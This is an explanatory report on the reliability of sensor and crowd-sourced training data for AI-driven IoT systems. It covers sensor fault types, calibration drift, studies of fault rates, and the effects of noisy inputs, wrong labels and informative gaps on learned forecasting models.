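# Trustworthiness of sensor and social training data in AI-driven Internet of Things systems

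## What do connected devices learn from, and what makes that data trustworthy?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data over a network. An actuator is a part, such as a valve, lock or fan, that changes something in the physical world. Some connected devices follow fixed rules, while others act on the output of a machine-learning model, a mathematical function whose parameters a computer adjusts to fit a set of past examples, called the training data. *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things* (Toussaint and Ding, 2020) surveys uses that include detecting electricity theft, noticing falls and predicting traffic. In all of these uses, errors in the training data can make the device do the wrong thing.

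Most AI-driven IoT systems still use a model trained in advance for one task, according to *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026). Computation can happen on the device, on nearby "edge" machines such as gateways, or in distant data centres (the cloud). The paper proposes adding agents, which are programs built on language models that plan several steps ahead and call tools. Some of those calls have physical effects. In the proposed design, a safety module checks each call against operating limits. It doesn't check the sensor reading behind the call, so it could approve an order to close a vent based on a false measurement.

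### A city with 100 sensors

Suppose a city mounts 100 air-quality sensors on lamp posts. They measure PM2.5, particles at most 2.5 micrometres across that can reach deep into the lungs. Each sensor sends one average an hour, so the city collects 2,400 readings a day and 876,000 a year. Residents also rate the air from 1 to 5 through a phone app. A forecasting model trained on the readings and ratings predicts pollution in each district for the hours ahead. When a forecast passes a set limit, the system sends alerts to phones and switches school ventilation to filtered air. The city's best source of ground truth (the actual value, or the best available measurement of it) is a pair of official reference stations, which are far more precise than the lamp-post sensors.

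Most parts of this imagined city already exist. The City of Chicago's *Open Air Chicago Hour Aggregations* holds hourly data from 277 sensors installed in summer 2025. The University of Illinois Chicago, which runs the network with the city, says each sensor is less than a mile from the next. Residents can watch a live map and report high pollution to city services, according to The Chicago Reporter. *Smell Pittsburgh* (Cross, Dille and colleagues, 2019) went further by training a model on residents' odour reports and air-quality measurements, then using it to warn people of coming smells.

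### One reading, from the air to the ventilation switch

For example, between eight and nine on a damp morning, the air around sensor 41, beside a bus depot, averages 40 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. A cheap particle sensor's transducer, the part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, measures how much light the particles scatter rather than their weight. Damp makes particles swell and scatter more light, so the signal corresponds to 50 micrograms. A fault, such as a dirty lens or an ageing light source, could distort it further.

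A converter then rounds the signal to one of a fixed number of levels and adds a timestamp. Rounding introduces little error. The scale's upper limit introduces more, because every concentration above it is recorded as the same value, and a wrong clock assigns a correct value to the wrong hour. Some devices also filter readings at this point. ITU's *Challenges of and guidelines to standardization on artificial intelligence of things* (2023), a technical paper from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends collecting only data that is valid for the service in question. This saves storage and transmission, but nobody can re-examine the readings a device discards.

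Readings then travel over wireless links, which Toussaint and Ding (2020) describe as lossy and noisy in *Machine Learning Systems in the IoT*. The losses may not be random. If the link drops for the twenty minutes in which the buses pull out, the remaining forty minutes average 44, and the database stores 44 as the mean for the hour, with no sign that a third of the hour is missing. Chicago's dataset had a bigger gap, but it was visible because the columns for the black-carbon modules, which were offline at launch, were blank.

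Once the data is stored, the city's software cleans it by multiplying every raw value by 0.8, a correction that engineers derived by running some sensors next to the reference stations. This would have turned the full hour's value of 50 into exactly 40, but with minutes missing, it turns 44 into 35. The record is wrong even though the correction works as designed, because no later step accounted for the lost minutes. Chicago publishes both the raw and corrected figures so that anyone can undo the correction, and has placed extra sensors at federal monitoring sites to work out a possible local correction. It also withholds measurements that fail automated quality checks, though researchers can request them, which is useful because a real plume of smoke can look much like a malfunction.

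To train a model, the city needs labels, which are the correct answers for each example. A forecasting model gets its labels from later readings, so the nine o'clock reading is the label for the forecast made at eight. Sensor 41 therefore supplies both the inputs and the labels, and a model that reproduces the sensor's errors will score well when the city tests it against the sensor's own records. Exposing those errors takes an independent instrument, and those are scarce. *In-field Calibration of Low-Cost Sensors through XGBoost & Aggregate Sensor Data* (2025) responds to this scarcity by calibrating the low-cost sensors that cities use to fill the gaps between high-precision stations. In *Ground-Level Near Real-Time Modeling for PM2.5 Pollution Prediction*, Fox and Hanson (2026) instead use a model to estimate concentrations between official US stations. Both approaches leave most streets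 with estimates rather than ground truth.

Training fits the model's parameters to these pairs, and the model then goes into service. A very crude forecaster might predict that the next hour will match the last. With such a forecaster and a limit of 38, the true value of 40 would have switched the school ventilation, but the recorded value of 35 does not.

According to *AI-Aided and AI-Oriented Integrated Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), the quality of sensing determines what information is available to later steps, and communication limits how much of it arrives and how accurately. Processing can add errors of its own, which affect every step that follows. Toussaint and Ding repeat a comparison of data errors in machine learning to bugs in software code.

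### Training and use

A false reading can cause longer-lasting errors when it is in a model's training data than when the model receives it during use. During use, a spurious reading of 300 might trigger one needless alert, which stops at the next correct reading. If the model was trained on that reading, the error can affect the thousands or even millions of predictions it makes before anyone retrains it.

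A single bad training example, such as one false reading of 300 among 876,000 readings, will probably have no visible effect on the forecaster. A consistent error is more dangerous. If sensor 41 reads low for a year, it contributes 8,760 examples that wrongly show clean air at the depot. Repairing the sensor corrects the inputs, but the forecaster may keep predicting clean air until the city retrains it on better records.

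Attackers can alter the training data, which is called data poisoning, or alter an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, which is called evasion.

Training and use are becoming harder to separate, because this year's inputs become examples the next time the city retrains. The agents that Sevinç and colleagues propose also keep a long-term memory of past incidents and device behaviour, which they consult when making decisions. A false entry there can affect every later decision that draws on it, even though no model parameter has changed. *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026) describes a closed loop in which devices sense, models decide, machines act, and the results come back as new observations. The data in such a loop partly records the system's own past behaviour.

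### Data from people

Social data is data that people supply or that someone infers from their behaviour. It includes drivers' reports of traffic jams, posts about a burning smell, star ratings, volunteers' labels on photographs of smoke, and records of phones' movements. Cross and colleagues list earlier systems that collected such data: Ushahidi gathered crisis reports by text message, NoiseTube mapped urban noise through people's phones, and Tiramisu combined bus passengers' location data with their reports of problems.

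These kinds of data can be wrong in different ways. A phone trace contains no statements, so nobody can lie in it in the ordinary sense, but it records phones rather than people, and some people carry none or two. A post about smoke may refer to a different street or last week's fire. Ratings depend on the rater, since two residents may give the same thing a 3 and a 5. Wrong labels pose the most direct risk, because they enter training as correct answers.

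Cross and colleagues compare human reports with sensor data. Human reports show how pollution affects people, but they are noisy, ambiguous and hard to put on a consistent scale. Sensors give dense and reliable measurements but cannot show how pollution affects daily life. Lamp-post sensors are less reliable in damp air, however. The researchers' app removed one source of error in human reports by recording time and position automatically. People who complained to the health department by phone or website often could not remember exactly when and where they had smelled something.

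When enough residents had reported bad odours within an hour, the app notified other users, asked whether they had noticed them too and urged them to submit a report. This makes sense as a way to keep people involved, but it makes the reports harder to use as evidence, because those that follow a notice are not independent observations.

Some data falls between the two categories because instruments take the readings but people choose where. In *Detecting Urban PM2.5 Hotspots with Mobile Sensing and Gaussian Process Regression* (Perry, 2025), volunteers in Kigali carried particle sensors on their journeys through the city, so the method had to handle uneven coverage as well as changes in background pollution.

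### Three tests

Whether training data deserves trust comes down to three separate tests:

- **Accuracy:** does the data match the world?
- **Coverage:** does it represent the cases in which the model will act?
- **Integrity:** has anyone altered it?

Data can be sound on any two of accuracy, coverage and integrity and still fail on the third. If 100 sensors are spread evenly over the city and nobody has tampered with them, but they all read a fifth too low, the data fails only on accuracy. If 100 perfect instruments stand along the main roads, with none in the valley where people burn wood, the data fails on coverage. If a contractor fills gaps in the record with plausible invented numbers, the data fails on integrity, even though those numbers may be close enough to the truth to pass a spot check. Comparing readings with a reference instrument tests accuracy, and comparing sensor sites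 with the places where the alerts apply tests coverage. Checking integrity requires provenance, a record of where the data came from and what happened to it.

Honest operators alter data all the time. The 0.8 correction is one example, and another is the Pittsburgh map, on which Cross and colleagues shifted report locations to protect residents' privacy. A change should therefore fail the integrity test only if nobody authorised or disclosed it.

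Coverage is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a model can have a good average score without it. *Predicting Spatiotemporal Mobile Sensing-Based PM2.5 Concentrations* (2026) presents a forecaster whose predictions deviate somewhat at higher concentrations, and judges the deviations too small to matter for high-pollution alerts. That may be right for the network studied. But an alert system acts at high concentrations, and a city with mostly clean air has few examples of them, so predictions for those hours should be scored separately.

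Official guidance tends to emphasise integrity. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued joint advice on protecting AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises the main risks it identifies as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, a change in the data over time. A city could guard against the first two and still train its forecasting model on data from badly calibrated sensors.

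### Why averaging removes only random error

More data can reduce random error, but not a bias that all the sensors share. When 100 sensors measure the same air, each reading can be written as the true value, plus the shared bias, plus a random error that differs from sensor to sensor. If the random errors are independent, with a standard deviation (typical size) of σ, averaging n sensors reduces the standard deviation to σ/√n. With σ at 10 micrograms, averaging 100 sensors reduces it to 1 microgram.

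Averaging does not remove a bias that all the sensors share. If every sensor reads 5 units too high, so does the average, whether the city owns 100 sensors or a million. More data makes this systematic error more misleading, because the average looks more precise but is just as wrong.

Whether an error is systematic depends on which readings are averaged. Averaging one sensor's readings over time does not remove that sensor's consistent error. Averaging across many sensors reduces such errors, provided they are unrelated and don't tend in the same direction. Neither method removes an error caused by a design flaw in the whole product line.

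The independence of the sensors' errors matters as much as the number of sensors. If the random errors of any two sensors have a correlation of only 0.1, perhaps because the same weather disturbs them all, the standard deviation of the average is about 3.3 instead of 1, and adding sensors cannot reduce it below about 3.2. Reports from the residents whom a notification prompted have the same problem.

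Adversarial error is error that someone introduces deliberately. An attacker who controls 4 of the 100 sensors and adds 50 to each reading raises the average by 2, and adding 500 raises it by 20. Averaging dilutes the attack, but the attacker can choose how much to add and stay below the threshold of whatever alarm the city has installed. Collecting more data doesn't help either if the attacker can add false sources as fast as the city adds genuine ones.

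### An early policy framework

Well before language-model agents arrived, policy bodies had noticed that these systems mix devices, software and people. Lee's *Report on AI and IoT in Security Aspects* (2018), a discussion draft for the ITU, divides trust into physical, cyber and social types. The division goes back to the ITU's 2017 recommendation *Overview of trust provisioning in information and communication technology infrastructures and services*, which the agency lists as in force.

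Physical trust concerns sensors, actuators and other devices, and depends on whether they can do their task, remain stable and work with other devices. Cyber trust applies the same criteria to computing and communication, where integrity means that data is "not accidentally or maliciously altered or destroyed". This covers both the lost twenty minutes and a deliberate forgery. Social trust concerns people and organisations, and depends on their ability, honesty and benevolence. In the example city, sensor 41 falls under physical trust, the database under cyber trust and the residents with the app under social trust.

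Lee also asks for trust at every stage from collection through analysis to action, and warns that wrong data can have various causes. The division works well for identifying who or what might let the city down, but it rates the sources one at a time. The wood-burning valley would still have no sensor even if every existing sensor were sound, every server secure and every resident honest.

By 2023 the ITU had taken up that problem in a technical paper on AI in connected devices. The paper calls for data that covers different situations and for operators to be able to remove biased data before training. Removing data helps when a sensor reads low, but not in the valley, where there are no readings.

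## How do sensors fail, and how often?

A working sensor's readings rise and fall with the quantity it measures. Balzano, Ramanathan and Graham (2005), in *An Investigation of Sensor Data Integrity*, describe the relationship with a simple formula:

*reading = offset + gain × true value + noise*

The offset is an amount the sensor adds regardless of what is in the air. The gain is the factor by which it multiplies the true value, and the noise is random scatter. A perfectly calibrated sensor has an offset of 0 and a gain of 1. Balzano and colleagues let all three terms change over time, since a sensor can work correctly when it leaves the factory and become faulty later.

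### Eight kinds of fault

In the table, x is the true value, y is the reading and t is the time. The formulas omit ordinary noise except where noise is the fault. The formulas for drift, spikes, excess noise and stuck values follow *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026), a paper on finding failed sensors in smart homes.

| Fault | Formula | Example, in micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre |
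|---|---|---|
| Offset | y = x + a | With a = 6, true values of 5 and 40 become 11 and 46 |
| Gain | y = b × x | With b = 0.8, true values of 5 and 40 become 4 and 32 |
| Drift | y = x + d(t), where d steadily grows or shrinks | At half a microgram a month, a true 40 reads 43 after six months and 46 after a year |
| Spike | y = x + j, for one reading or a few | 40, 41, 300, 39 |
| Excess noise | y = x + e, where e scatters far more than usual | 40, 12, 77, 31 in steady air |
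| Stuck value | y = s | 17, 17, 17, 17 while traffic builds up and clears |
| Missing data | no y | Nothing arrives for the twenty minutes in which the buses leave |
| Timing error | y(t) = x(t − h) | With h = 1 hour, the eight o'clock peak appears at nine |

Engineers can rarely identify a fault from a single reading. On the damp morning at the bus depot, sensor 41 turned a true 40 into 50, which could result from either a gain of 1.25 or an offset of 10. These faults produce different readings only at other concentrations. A true 20 would become 25 with the gain fault and 30 with the offset. The city's correction, which multiplies every reading by 0.8, repairs the gain fault exactly but turns the 30 into 24 instead of 20. Engineers therefore need to compare a sensor with a reference instrument in both clean and dirty air before choosing a correction.

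### What causes them

A weak battery can produce several faults at once. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan found in *Sensor Faults* (2010) that temperature sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley sent a mixture of noisy and stuck values in their last few days, when their lithium cells could no longer supply enough voltage. Short circuits can produce abnormally high or low readings that look like spikes or noise. A faulty converter made one lake sensor record four to five times the true concentration of chlorophyll. Software errors during transmission or logging can also create spikes in data from a sound sensor.

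Drift usually comes from ageing and dirt. *Long-term evaluation of commercial air quality sensors* (Diez, Lacy and colleagues, 2024) reports that particles settle inside the sampling chambers of optical sensors and that the chemical composition of electrochemical gas sensors gradually changes. A sensor's surroundings can also distort its readings. *Recalibration of low-cost O3 and PM2.5 sensors* (Gäbel and Hertig, 2026) found that sunshine heated the sensor boxes and strongly biased the thermometers inside, despite a fan. Because this kind of error depends on sunshine, it follows a daily cycle.

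Missing data often starts in the wireless network, and resending lost readings uses battery power, according to Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang's *Sensor data quality* (2020). Timing errors arise when a device's clock loses synchronisation with the rest of the network, or when working clocks are set to different time zones. Gäbel and Hertig's boxes kept universal time, while the reference station beside them kept Central European Time, an hour ahead. If the researchers had not adjusted for this, every morning peak would have appeared in the wrong hour, making accurate sensors look inaccurate.

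### Sensors that keep sending false values

Some faults shut a sensor down, while others leave it running and sending wrong data. Borhani and colleagues call these fail-stop and non-fail-stop faults. Engineers also say that a sensor "fails dirty" when it keeps sending false values that may look plausible. These faults can be harder to notice than a shutdown, which leaves a visible gap in the record. For example, in a city where the air usually contains about 12 micrograms, a sensor stuck at 12 can appear to work until pollution rises and its reading doesn't change.

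Calibration faults (offset, gain and drift) are the hardest to see because the data keep their normal daily pattern. Suppose a sensor has an offset of 5 and a gain of 0.6. If the true values are 10 micrograms at night, 40 in the rush hour and 20 in the afternoon, it records 11, 29 and 17. The rush-hour reading is 11 micrograms too low, but the peak still comes at the right time, the night is still the cleanest part of the day, and no reading jumps or sticks. The correlation between the readings and the true values is also 1, because a constant offset and a positive constant gain don't affect correlation.

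Sharma and colleagues give the example of an outdoor thermometer whose readings are all off by a constant but still rise by day and fall by night. In 2010, they considered detecting calibration errors an open problem when engineers had neither ground truth nor a model of how the sensor should behave.

Expensive instruments can have the same problem. In Manchester, Diez and colleagues installed a nitrogen dioxide analyser as an extra reference beside the site's usual one. It still had the calibration from its earlier use in York, and nobody noticed that one of its components had failed mechanically. Its readings closely tracked those of the usual reference, with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 means that a straight line fits the two sets of readings perfectly. But they rose by only 0.69 units for every one-unit rise in the usual reference's readings. The analyser no longer met the European requirement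 that a reference instrument's uncertainty be at most 15%.

This failure involved no learned model, but it could easily have misled people judging other equipment. A low-cost sensor that the researchers compared with both analysers agreed better with the faulty one, so it would have looked more accurate than it was if that analyser had been the only reference on the site. The example city relies on two reference stations to correct 100 sensors, so an unnoticed fault at either could affect many of the corrections.

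### How often faults occur

Sharma and colleagues made the most detailed counts of faulty readings, using data from four deployments. They looked for three types of fault: short spikes, periods of excess noise, and constant values far above or below the normal range. They used several detection methods, but only one of the datasets suited every method.

The largest dataset came from SensorScope, a network of 64 outdoor weather stations that recorded the temperature every 30 seconds for six months. Less than 0.01% of the samples had faults, all of them spikes. Some stations had none, while the worst had spikes in more than 0.07% of its samples.

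Spikes were again the main fault on Great Duck Island, where researchers took readings every five minutes for three months. They were most common in the light sensors, affecting about one in every 2,000 samples.

The laboratory in Berkeley, where 54 devices measured temperature, had many more faults. They filled the last days of the record as the batteries ran down. Sharma and colleagues report that close to 20% of the samples in one of their datasets were faulty. They don't name the dataset in that passage, but it is almost certainly this one, since the other two long deployments had so few faults.

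In the fourth deployment, nine buoys on a Californian lake measured chlorophyll every ten seconds for a little over a day. Four had the converter fault, and 35% of the values from the worst buoy were wrong. The paper reports a range of 15 to 35% across devices in one dataset, and attributes such high shares to faults that people do not detect promptly. An unnoticed fault that starts in the first hour can corrupt most of a short record.

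Missing readings were far more common than faulty ones in two of these deployments. In Berkeley, only half of the temperature samples reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, 15 of the 30 devices had readings from the whole period, but each of these was missing more than 60% of its samples on at least 18 days.

### Why one average would mislead

Averaging these results would not give a fault rate that describes either network, and the average would depend on the method used. The mean of 0.01% for the weather stations and 20% for the laboratory is about 10%. Pooling the samples gives roughly 1.2%, because the weather stations produced some 32 million samples and the laboratory only about 2 million.

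The same average error rate can also result from very different problems. If 1% of the example city's 876,000 yearly readings are wrong, those 8,760 readings might be scattered over the whole network, with each sensor wrong for about 88 hours in the year. The city would then have a little noise everywhere. They might instead be one sensor's entire output for the year, which would leave the city with no valid record for one neighbourhood.

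Faults can also cluster in time. Sharma and colleagues report that all the devices at the Berkeley laboratory ran out of power at about the same time, which ruled out estimating one sensor's reading from its neighbours'. Their finding that faults are not correlated in space or time therefore does not hold as a general rule. A city that installs 100 identical batteries in the same week should expect them to run out at about the same time.

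The fault rate also depends on what counts as a fault. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2007), in *On the Prevalence of Sensor Faults in Real-World Deployments*, an earlier version of the same research, say they use the word loosely for any reading that looks abnormal to the eye or to a statistical test. They had confirmed the cause in only one case, the converter, so some of the spikes may have been real events. Neither version counts offset, gain or drift. All 64 weather stations could have read two degrees too high for six months, and the fault rate would still have been below 0.01%.

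The research literature does not supply a better average either. Teh and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and found that most dealt with missing data or faults such as outliers, bias and drift. That shows which errors researchers work on, but not how often those errors occur.

In a 2023 slide presentation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) advises that it is acceptable to put 2 to 10% of a network's low-cost sensors on an exclusion list, which would be 2 to 10 of the 100 sensors in the example city. This is a rule of thumb for managing a network with sensors to spare, not a measured failure rate. The agency recommends judging each sensor daily on the share of readings that arrive, the share that pass quality checks and the share that repeat the same value. If a device has two measuring channels, operators can also compare their readings. A sensor with a steady gain fault in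 both channels could pass all of these checks.

### How commercial air sensors age

The longest of those four deployments lasted six months, which is too short to show how a device holds up over several years. The QUANT study, which Diez and colleagues ran in Manchester, London and York from December 2019 to October 2022, tested 43 commercial air-quality devices against reference instruments. Between them the devices contained 119 gas sensors and 118 particle sensors. (The paper that describes the dataset, *QUANT*, counts 49 devices, because it lists 26 in the main part of the study instead of 20.)

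A common measure of a sensor's error is the root mean square error, or RMSE. To calculate it, one squares each difference between the sensor and the reference, averages the squares and takes the square root. Diez and colleagues split it into two parts:

*RMSE² = bias² + scatter²*

If a sensor reads 3 units too high on average and its readings scatter by 4 units around that average, its RMSE is 5. Separating bias from scatter is useful because subtracting 3 from every reading removes only the bias.

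Bias was the main problem in the long records of gas measurements that Diez and colleagues present. In one device's ozone readings, the bias was three to four times as large between March and July as in the rest of the year, on top of a gradual increase in the overall error. A calibration from January would have been badly wrong by June and partly right again by autumn. The nitrogen dioxide error rose more steadily. To correct it, the researchers used diffusion tubes, which cost about £5 each and absorb the gas to give an average over weeks. Adjusting the sensor's monthly average to match the tube's greatly reduced the error.

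For three of the four manufacturers that still had three identical devices running together at the end of the study, the devices also agreed less well with each other than they had two years earlier. Diez and colleagues suspect both worn hardware and calibrations that were by then 16 to 34 months old.

The particle sensors in one comparison did better. Four of the same make had RMSEs between 2.27 and 3.47, presumably in micrograms per cubic metre, although the paper gives a unit used for gases. But when the researchers moved one of the four from York to Manchester, the slope of its readings against the reference changed from 0.69 to 0.86, in line with the other three there. A difference in weather or in the particles themselves probably explains the change. The slope therefore depends on a sensor's location as well as its manufacture, and a correction that works beside a reference station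 may not work at another site.

More recent evidence suggests that particle sensors can age noticeably within a year. *Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments* (2026) tested a popular low-cost monitor after 11.5 months outdoors. With the correction formula that had been most accurate overall, the RMSE was 0.8 micrograms higher than for new sensors. The average error had shifted downward by 1.3 micrograms, so corrected readings were now too low. The study tested only five sensors over a short period, and earlier research on two-year-old sensors had found an increase in bias instead.

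A fixed correction can make stored readings too low when a sensor that reads high does so less as it ages. Suppose sensor 41's gain falls from 1.25 to 1.1. A true value of 40 then gives a raw reading of 44, which is closer to the truth than the old 50. But the city's software still multiplies by 0.8, the correction for the old gain, and stores about 35.

### How often to recalibrate

Gäbel and Hertig tested recalibration intervals by keeping two sensor boxes next to a reference station in Augsburg, Germany, for a year. They fitted correction formulas to the first five months of data and tested them on the following seven. For ozone, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.80–4.35 parts per billion in the first period to 3.62–5.84 in the second, depending on the box and the formula. For fine particles, it rose from 1.45–2.51 micrograms per cubic metre to 2.04–3.02.

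The researchers then simulated a system in which one box measures in the street while the other is recalibrated beside the reference station, with the two swapping every one, two or three months. Monthly swaps worked best for the gas sensors. With longer intervals, the bias in the ozone readings grew, partly because one of the boxes missed most of the summer data. The particle sensor hardly needed recalibration to meet the EPA's performance targets, which allow an RMSE of 7 micrograms for daily averages. After also applying the stricter European criteria, Gäbel and Hertig recommend monthly recalibration overall.

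Those results probably overstate somewhat how well recalibration works. The researchers fitted each recalibrated formula to data from all the available periods beside the reference station, including months after the ones they tested it on. A city correcting current readings would not have that later data. Both boxes also stayed at one site, so the swaps did not expose them to different streets.

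In Augsburg, the Sensirion SPS30 particle sensor reached an R² of 0.84 to 0.93 in the test period. In a ten-month London study, *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?* (2026), the same model reached only 0.74 and 0.58 at two sites. A low-cost nitrogen dioxide sensor in that study scored 0.23 and 0.37, and an ozone sensor failed calibration. Recalibrating more often would not help a sensor whose signal barely responds to the pollutant.

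There is still little evidence on real drift. Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, had 9 to 68 days of data from each of five devices in Brussels. They tested their drift detector by adding artificial drift to the recordings, and they caution that the results do not represent real ageing.

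Cost is the other obstacle. *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* (2025), a study of a network in New York City, points out that regular recalibration of a large network can cancel out the savings from using cheap sensors. To copy the Augsburg system, the example city would need a second set of 100 devices, which would cost between £30,000 and £860,000 at the 2019 prices in the QUANT study. Staff would have to make 100 swaps a month, and the two reference stations would need room for 50 devices each.

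## What do faulty readings do to a learned model?

A faulty reading can reach a model as an input in a training example, as the label of a training example, or as an input once the model is in use. The effects differ, but a forecasting model often faces all three because the same sensor supplies all the data. Cheng, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *RobustTSF*, cut a record into windows of 16 consecutive readings and trained a model to predict the reading after each window, so one false reading is the label of one example and an input in the next 16.

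### Noisy inputs flatten the slope

Suppose the example city's forecaster is a straight line that predicts the next hour's pollution, y, from this hour's. The true value this hour is x, and y rises by the true slope, β, for every unit that x rises. The city only has the reading w = x + u, where u is random noise unrelated to x or y. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives this slope:

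*learned slope = covariance of w and y / variance of w*

The noise adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the top of the fraction is still β times the variance of x. But it does add to the variance of the input, so the bottom grows:

*learned slope = true slope × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)*

If the signal variance is 100 and the noise variance is 25, a true slope of 1 becomes 100/125, or 0.8. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Statisticians call this effect attenuation or regression dilution.

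With average pollution of 20 micrograms, the fitted line is 20 + 0.8 × (reading − 20), so a reading of 40 gives a forecast of 36. This forecast is right as long as the inputs stay equally noisy. True values near the average are more common than extreme ones, so a reading of 40 is more often too high than too low. If pollution and noise both follow a normal distribution, the true values behind readings of 40 average exactly 36.

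Now the city installs a less noisy sensor. A reading of 40 means the true value is 40, but the model still forecasts 36, which is below the limit of 38 that switches the school ventilation. When the true value is 60, the model forecasts 52. Forecasts from the old sensor's readings were also too low on average in hours when the true value was high, but no other line would have had a smaller average squared error with such noisy inputs. After the upgrade, the city could avoid the error by retraining the model.

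The table shows the mean squared error in this example, assuming that pollution stays the same from one hour to the next.

| Model | Used with noisy readings | Used with clean readings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy readings (slope 0.8) | 20 | 4 |
| Trained on clean readings (slope 1) | 25 | 0 |

A learned model makes its largest errors when it is trained on clean readings and then used on noisy ones. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, found the same pattern in regression models, which predict a number, after adding errors to data on house prices, film ratings and used cars. The models lost the most accuracy when only the test inputs were noisy, and less when the training inputs were noisy too.

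If a city's forecasts are too low at the peaks, collecting more examples of smoky hours would not remove the attenuation. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the effect persists even with perfectly balanced data and perfect labels, although people sometimes blame it on a shortage of extreme examples or on noisy labels.

Adding sensors can reduce the flattening if they measure the same thing. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows that extra inputs can help when they are correlated with one another, but not when they are independent. Averaging readings from four sensors in the same air, each with independent noise, cuts the noise variance from 25 to 6.25 and raises the slope to 0.94.

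The formula also assumes that the error in the input is unrelated to the error in the label. Sensor 41 supplies both the input and the label, and damp can distort its readings for hours. If exactly the same error affects two consecutive readings, it adds 25 to the top of the fraction as well as the bottom, and the slope returns to 1. The slope looks correct, but the model is predicting the sensor's next reading, including its error, rather than the actual state of the air.

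### Wrong labels shift the forecast

Random errors in labels tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent errors do not. Suppose 10 of the city's 100 sensors come from a bad batch and read 15 units too high. They raise the network average by 1.5 units.

If the city trains a model to predict that average from the weather and the time of day, every forecast will be about 1.5 too high. Alerts meant for 38 will go out at 36.5. As with sensor 41, tests against the network's own records won't reveal the error. Repairing the ten sensors won't correct the forecasts until the city retrains the model, and the model will appear to become less accurate on the day of the repair.

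The result changes if the model also uses the network average as an input. With a slope of 1, the error in the input accounts for the whole error in the label, and repairing the sensors corrects the forecasts immediately. With a slope of 0.8, the model also learns a constant error of 0.3, which remains after the repair. The error can be much larger in a single district. If all ten bad sensors are in a district with 20 sensors, its average is 7.5 too high.

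The effect of a wrong label depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. If the labels are 15 too high in a random 10% of hours and correct in the rest, minimising the squared error moves the model towards the mean of the labels, which is 1.5 too high. Minimising the absolute error moves it towards the median, which shifts much less.

Cheng and colleagues prove that absolute error can resist this kind of fault. If the forecast lies between the true label and the false one, its distances from the two add up to 15. When d is the distance from the true label and 10% of labels are false, the average loss is:

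*0.9 × d + 0.1 × (15 − d) = 0.8 × d + 1.5*

The smallest loss is still at d = 0, the true label, as long as fewer than half of the labels are false. The argument fails when the forecast is not between the two labels, which happens often because pollution varies in ways that no model predicts. If the true values scatter normally around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5, the median moves by about 0.7, less than half the shift in the mean. Absolute error gives no protection against the bad batch, because all the labels are 1.5 too high and there is no correct majority.

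### When the gaps carry information

Missing readings do the least harm when every reading has the same chance of being lost. Sensors that fail in extreme conditions remove the examples that an alert system needs most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hours are smoky and average 60 micrograms, while the other 950 average 12. Smoke clogs the sensors, so the city loses the readings from 40 of the smoky hours but only 19 of the ordinary ones. The remaining readings average 12.5 instead of the true 14.4, and about 1% of them come from smoky hours instead of 5%.

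In this example, 40 of the 59 gaps occurred in smoke. If the model's input marks which readings are missing, and a reference station supplies the labels, the model can learn that a gap usually means smoke. This is useful until the cause of the gaps changes. A radio fault on a clear day could then produce a false alert, while sturdier sensors would remove the warning sign. If the sensor supplies the labels, the model can't learn this link, because an hour without a label normally drops out of training. Filling the gaps with a typical value of 12 is worse, since it labels the smokiest hours as clean.

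In the film data used by Budach and colleagues, a missing episode count was informative because it occurred only for films, not series. They recorded those gaps as 0 to preserve the information. For their experiments, they added gaps completely at random. These reduced the accuracy of every regression model, most of all when only the test data had gaps. The results may not apply to sensors that fail in smoke, because those gaps are not random.

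### Experiments that corrupt the training data

Cheng and colleagues corrupted records of electricity use and road traffic, trained neural networks on them, and tested the networks on clean data. The faults were a constant offset, a fixed value in place of the reading, and large random errors. Because the faults were in the series itself, they affected both inputs and labels. The table gives the mean absolute error, in standard deviations of the data, when 30% of the training readings were corrupted.

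| Training readings | Electricity, squared loss | Electricity, absolute loss | Traffic, squared loss | Traffic, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 0.187 | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.194 |
| Constant offset | 0.239 | 0.206 | 0.233 | 0.231 |
| Fixed value | 0.305 | 0.225 | 0.446 | 0.295 |
| Random errors | 0.227 | 0.210 | 0.292 | 0.233 |

Fixed values, which imitate missing data, did the most damage. Absolute loss usually helped, but it made almost no difference when the traffic data had constant offsets. The proof does not cover that case, because it assumes clean inputs.

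These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the point in training at which each network performed best on the clean test set, and a city with only corrupted data could not identify that point. With squared loss, the error for fixed values in the electricity data rose from 0.305 at that point to 0.354 by the end of training.

The position of a fault in the window also matters, because a model that predicts the next hour relies mostly on the latest readings. In a separate test with clean labels, the researchers added a constant offset to 20% of the input readings. The electricity forecast error stayed at 0.182 when the faults were at the start of the window but rose to 0.219 when they were at the end.

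Long-lasting faults can be worse than scattered ones. When the chance of a fault continuing to the next reading rose from 10% to 90%, the error rose from 0.206 to 0.479 with squared loss, but only from 0.201 to 0.206 with absolute loss. The settings imply that the share of corrupted readings also rose, from about 25% to 75%, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of duration.

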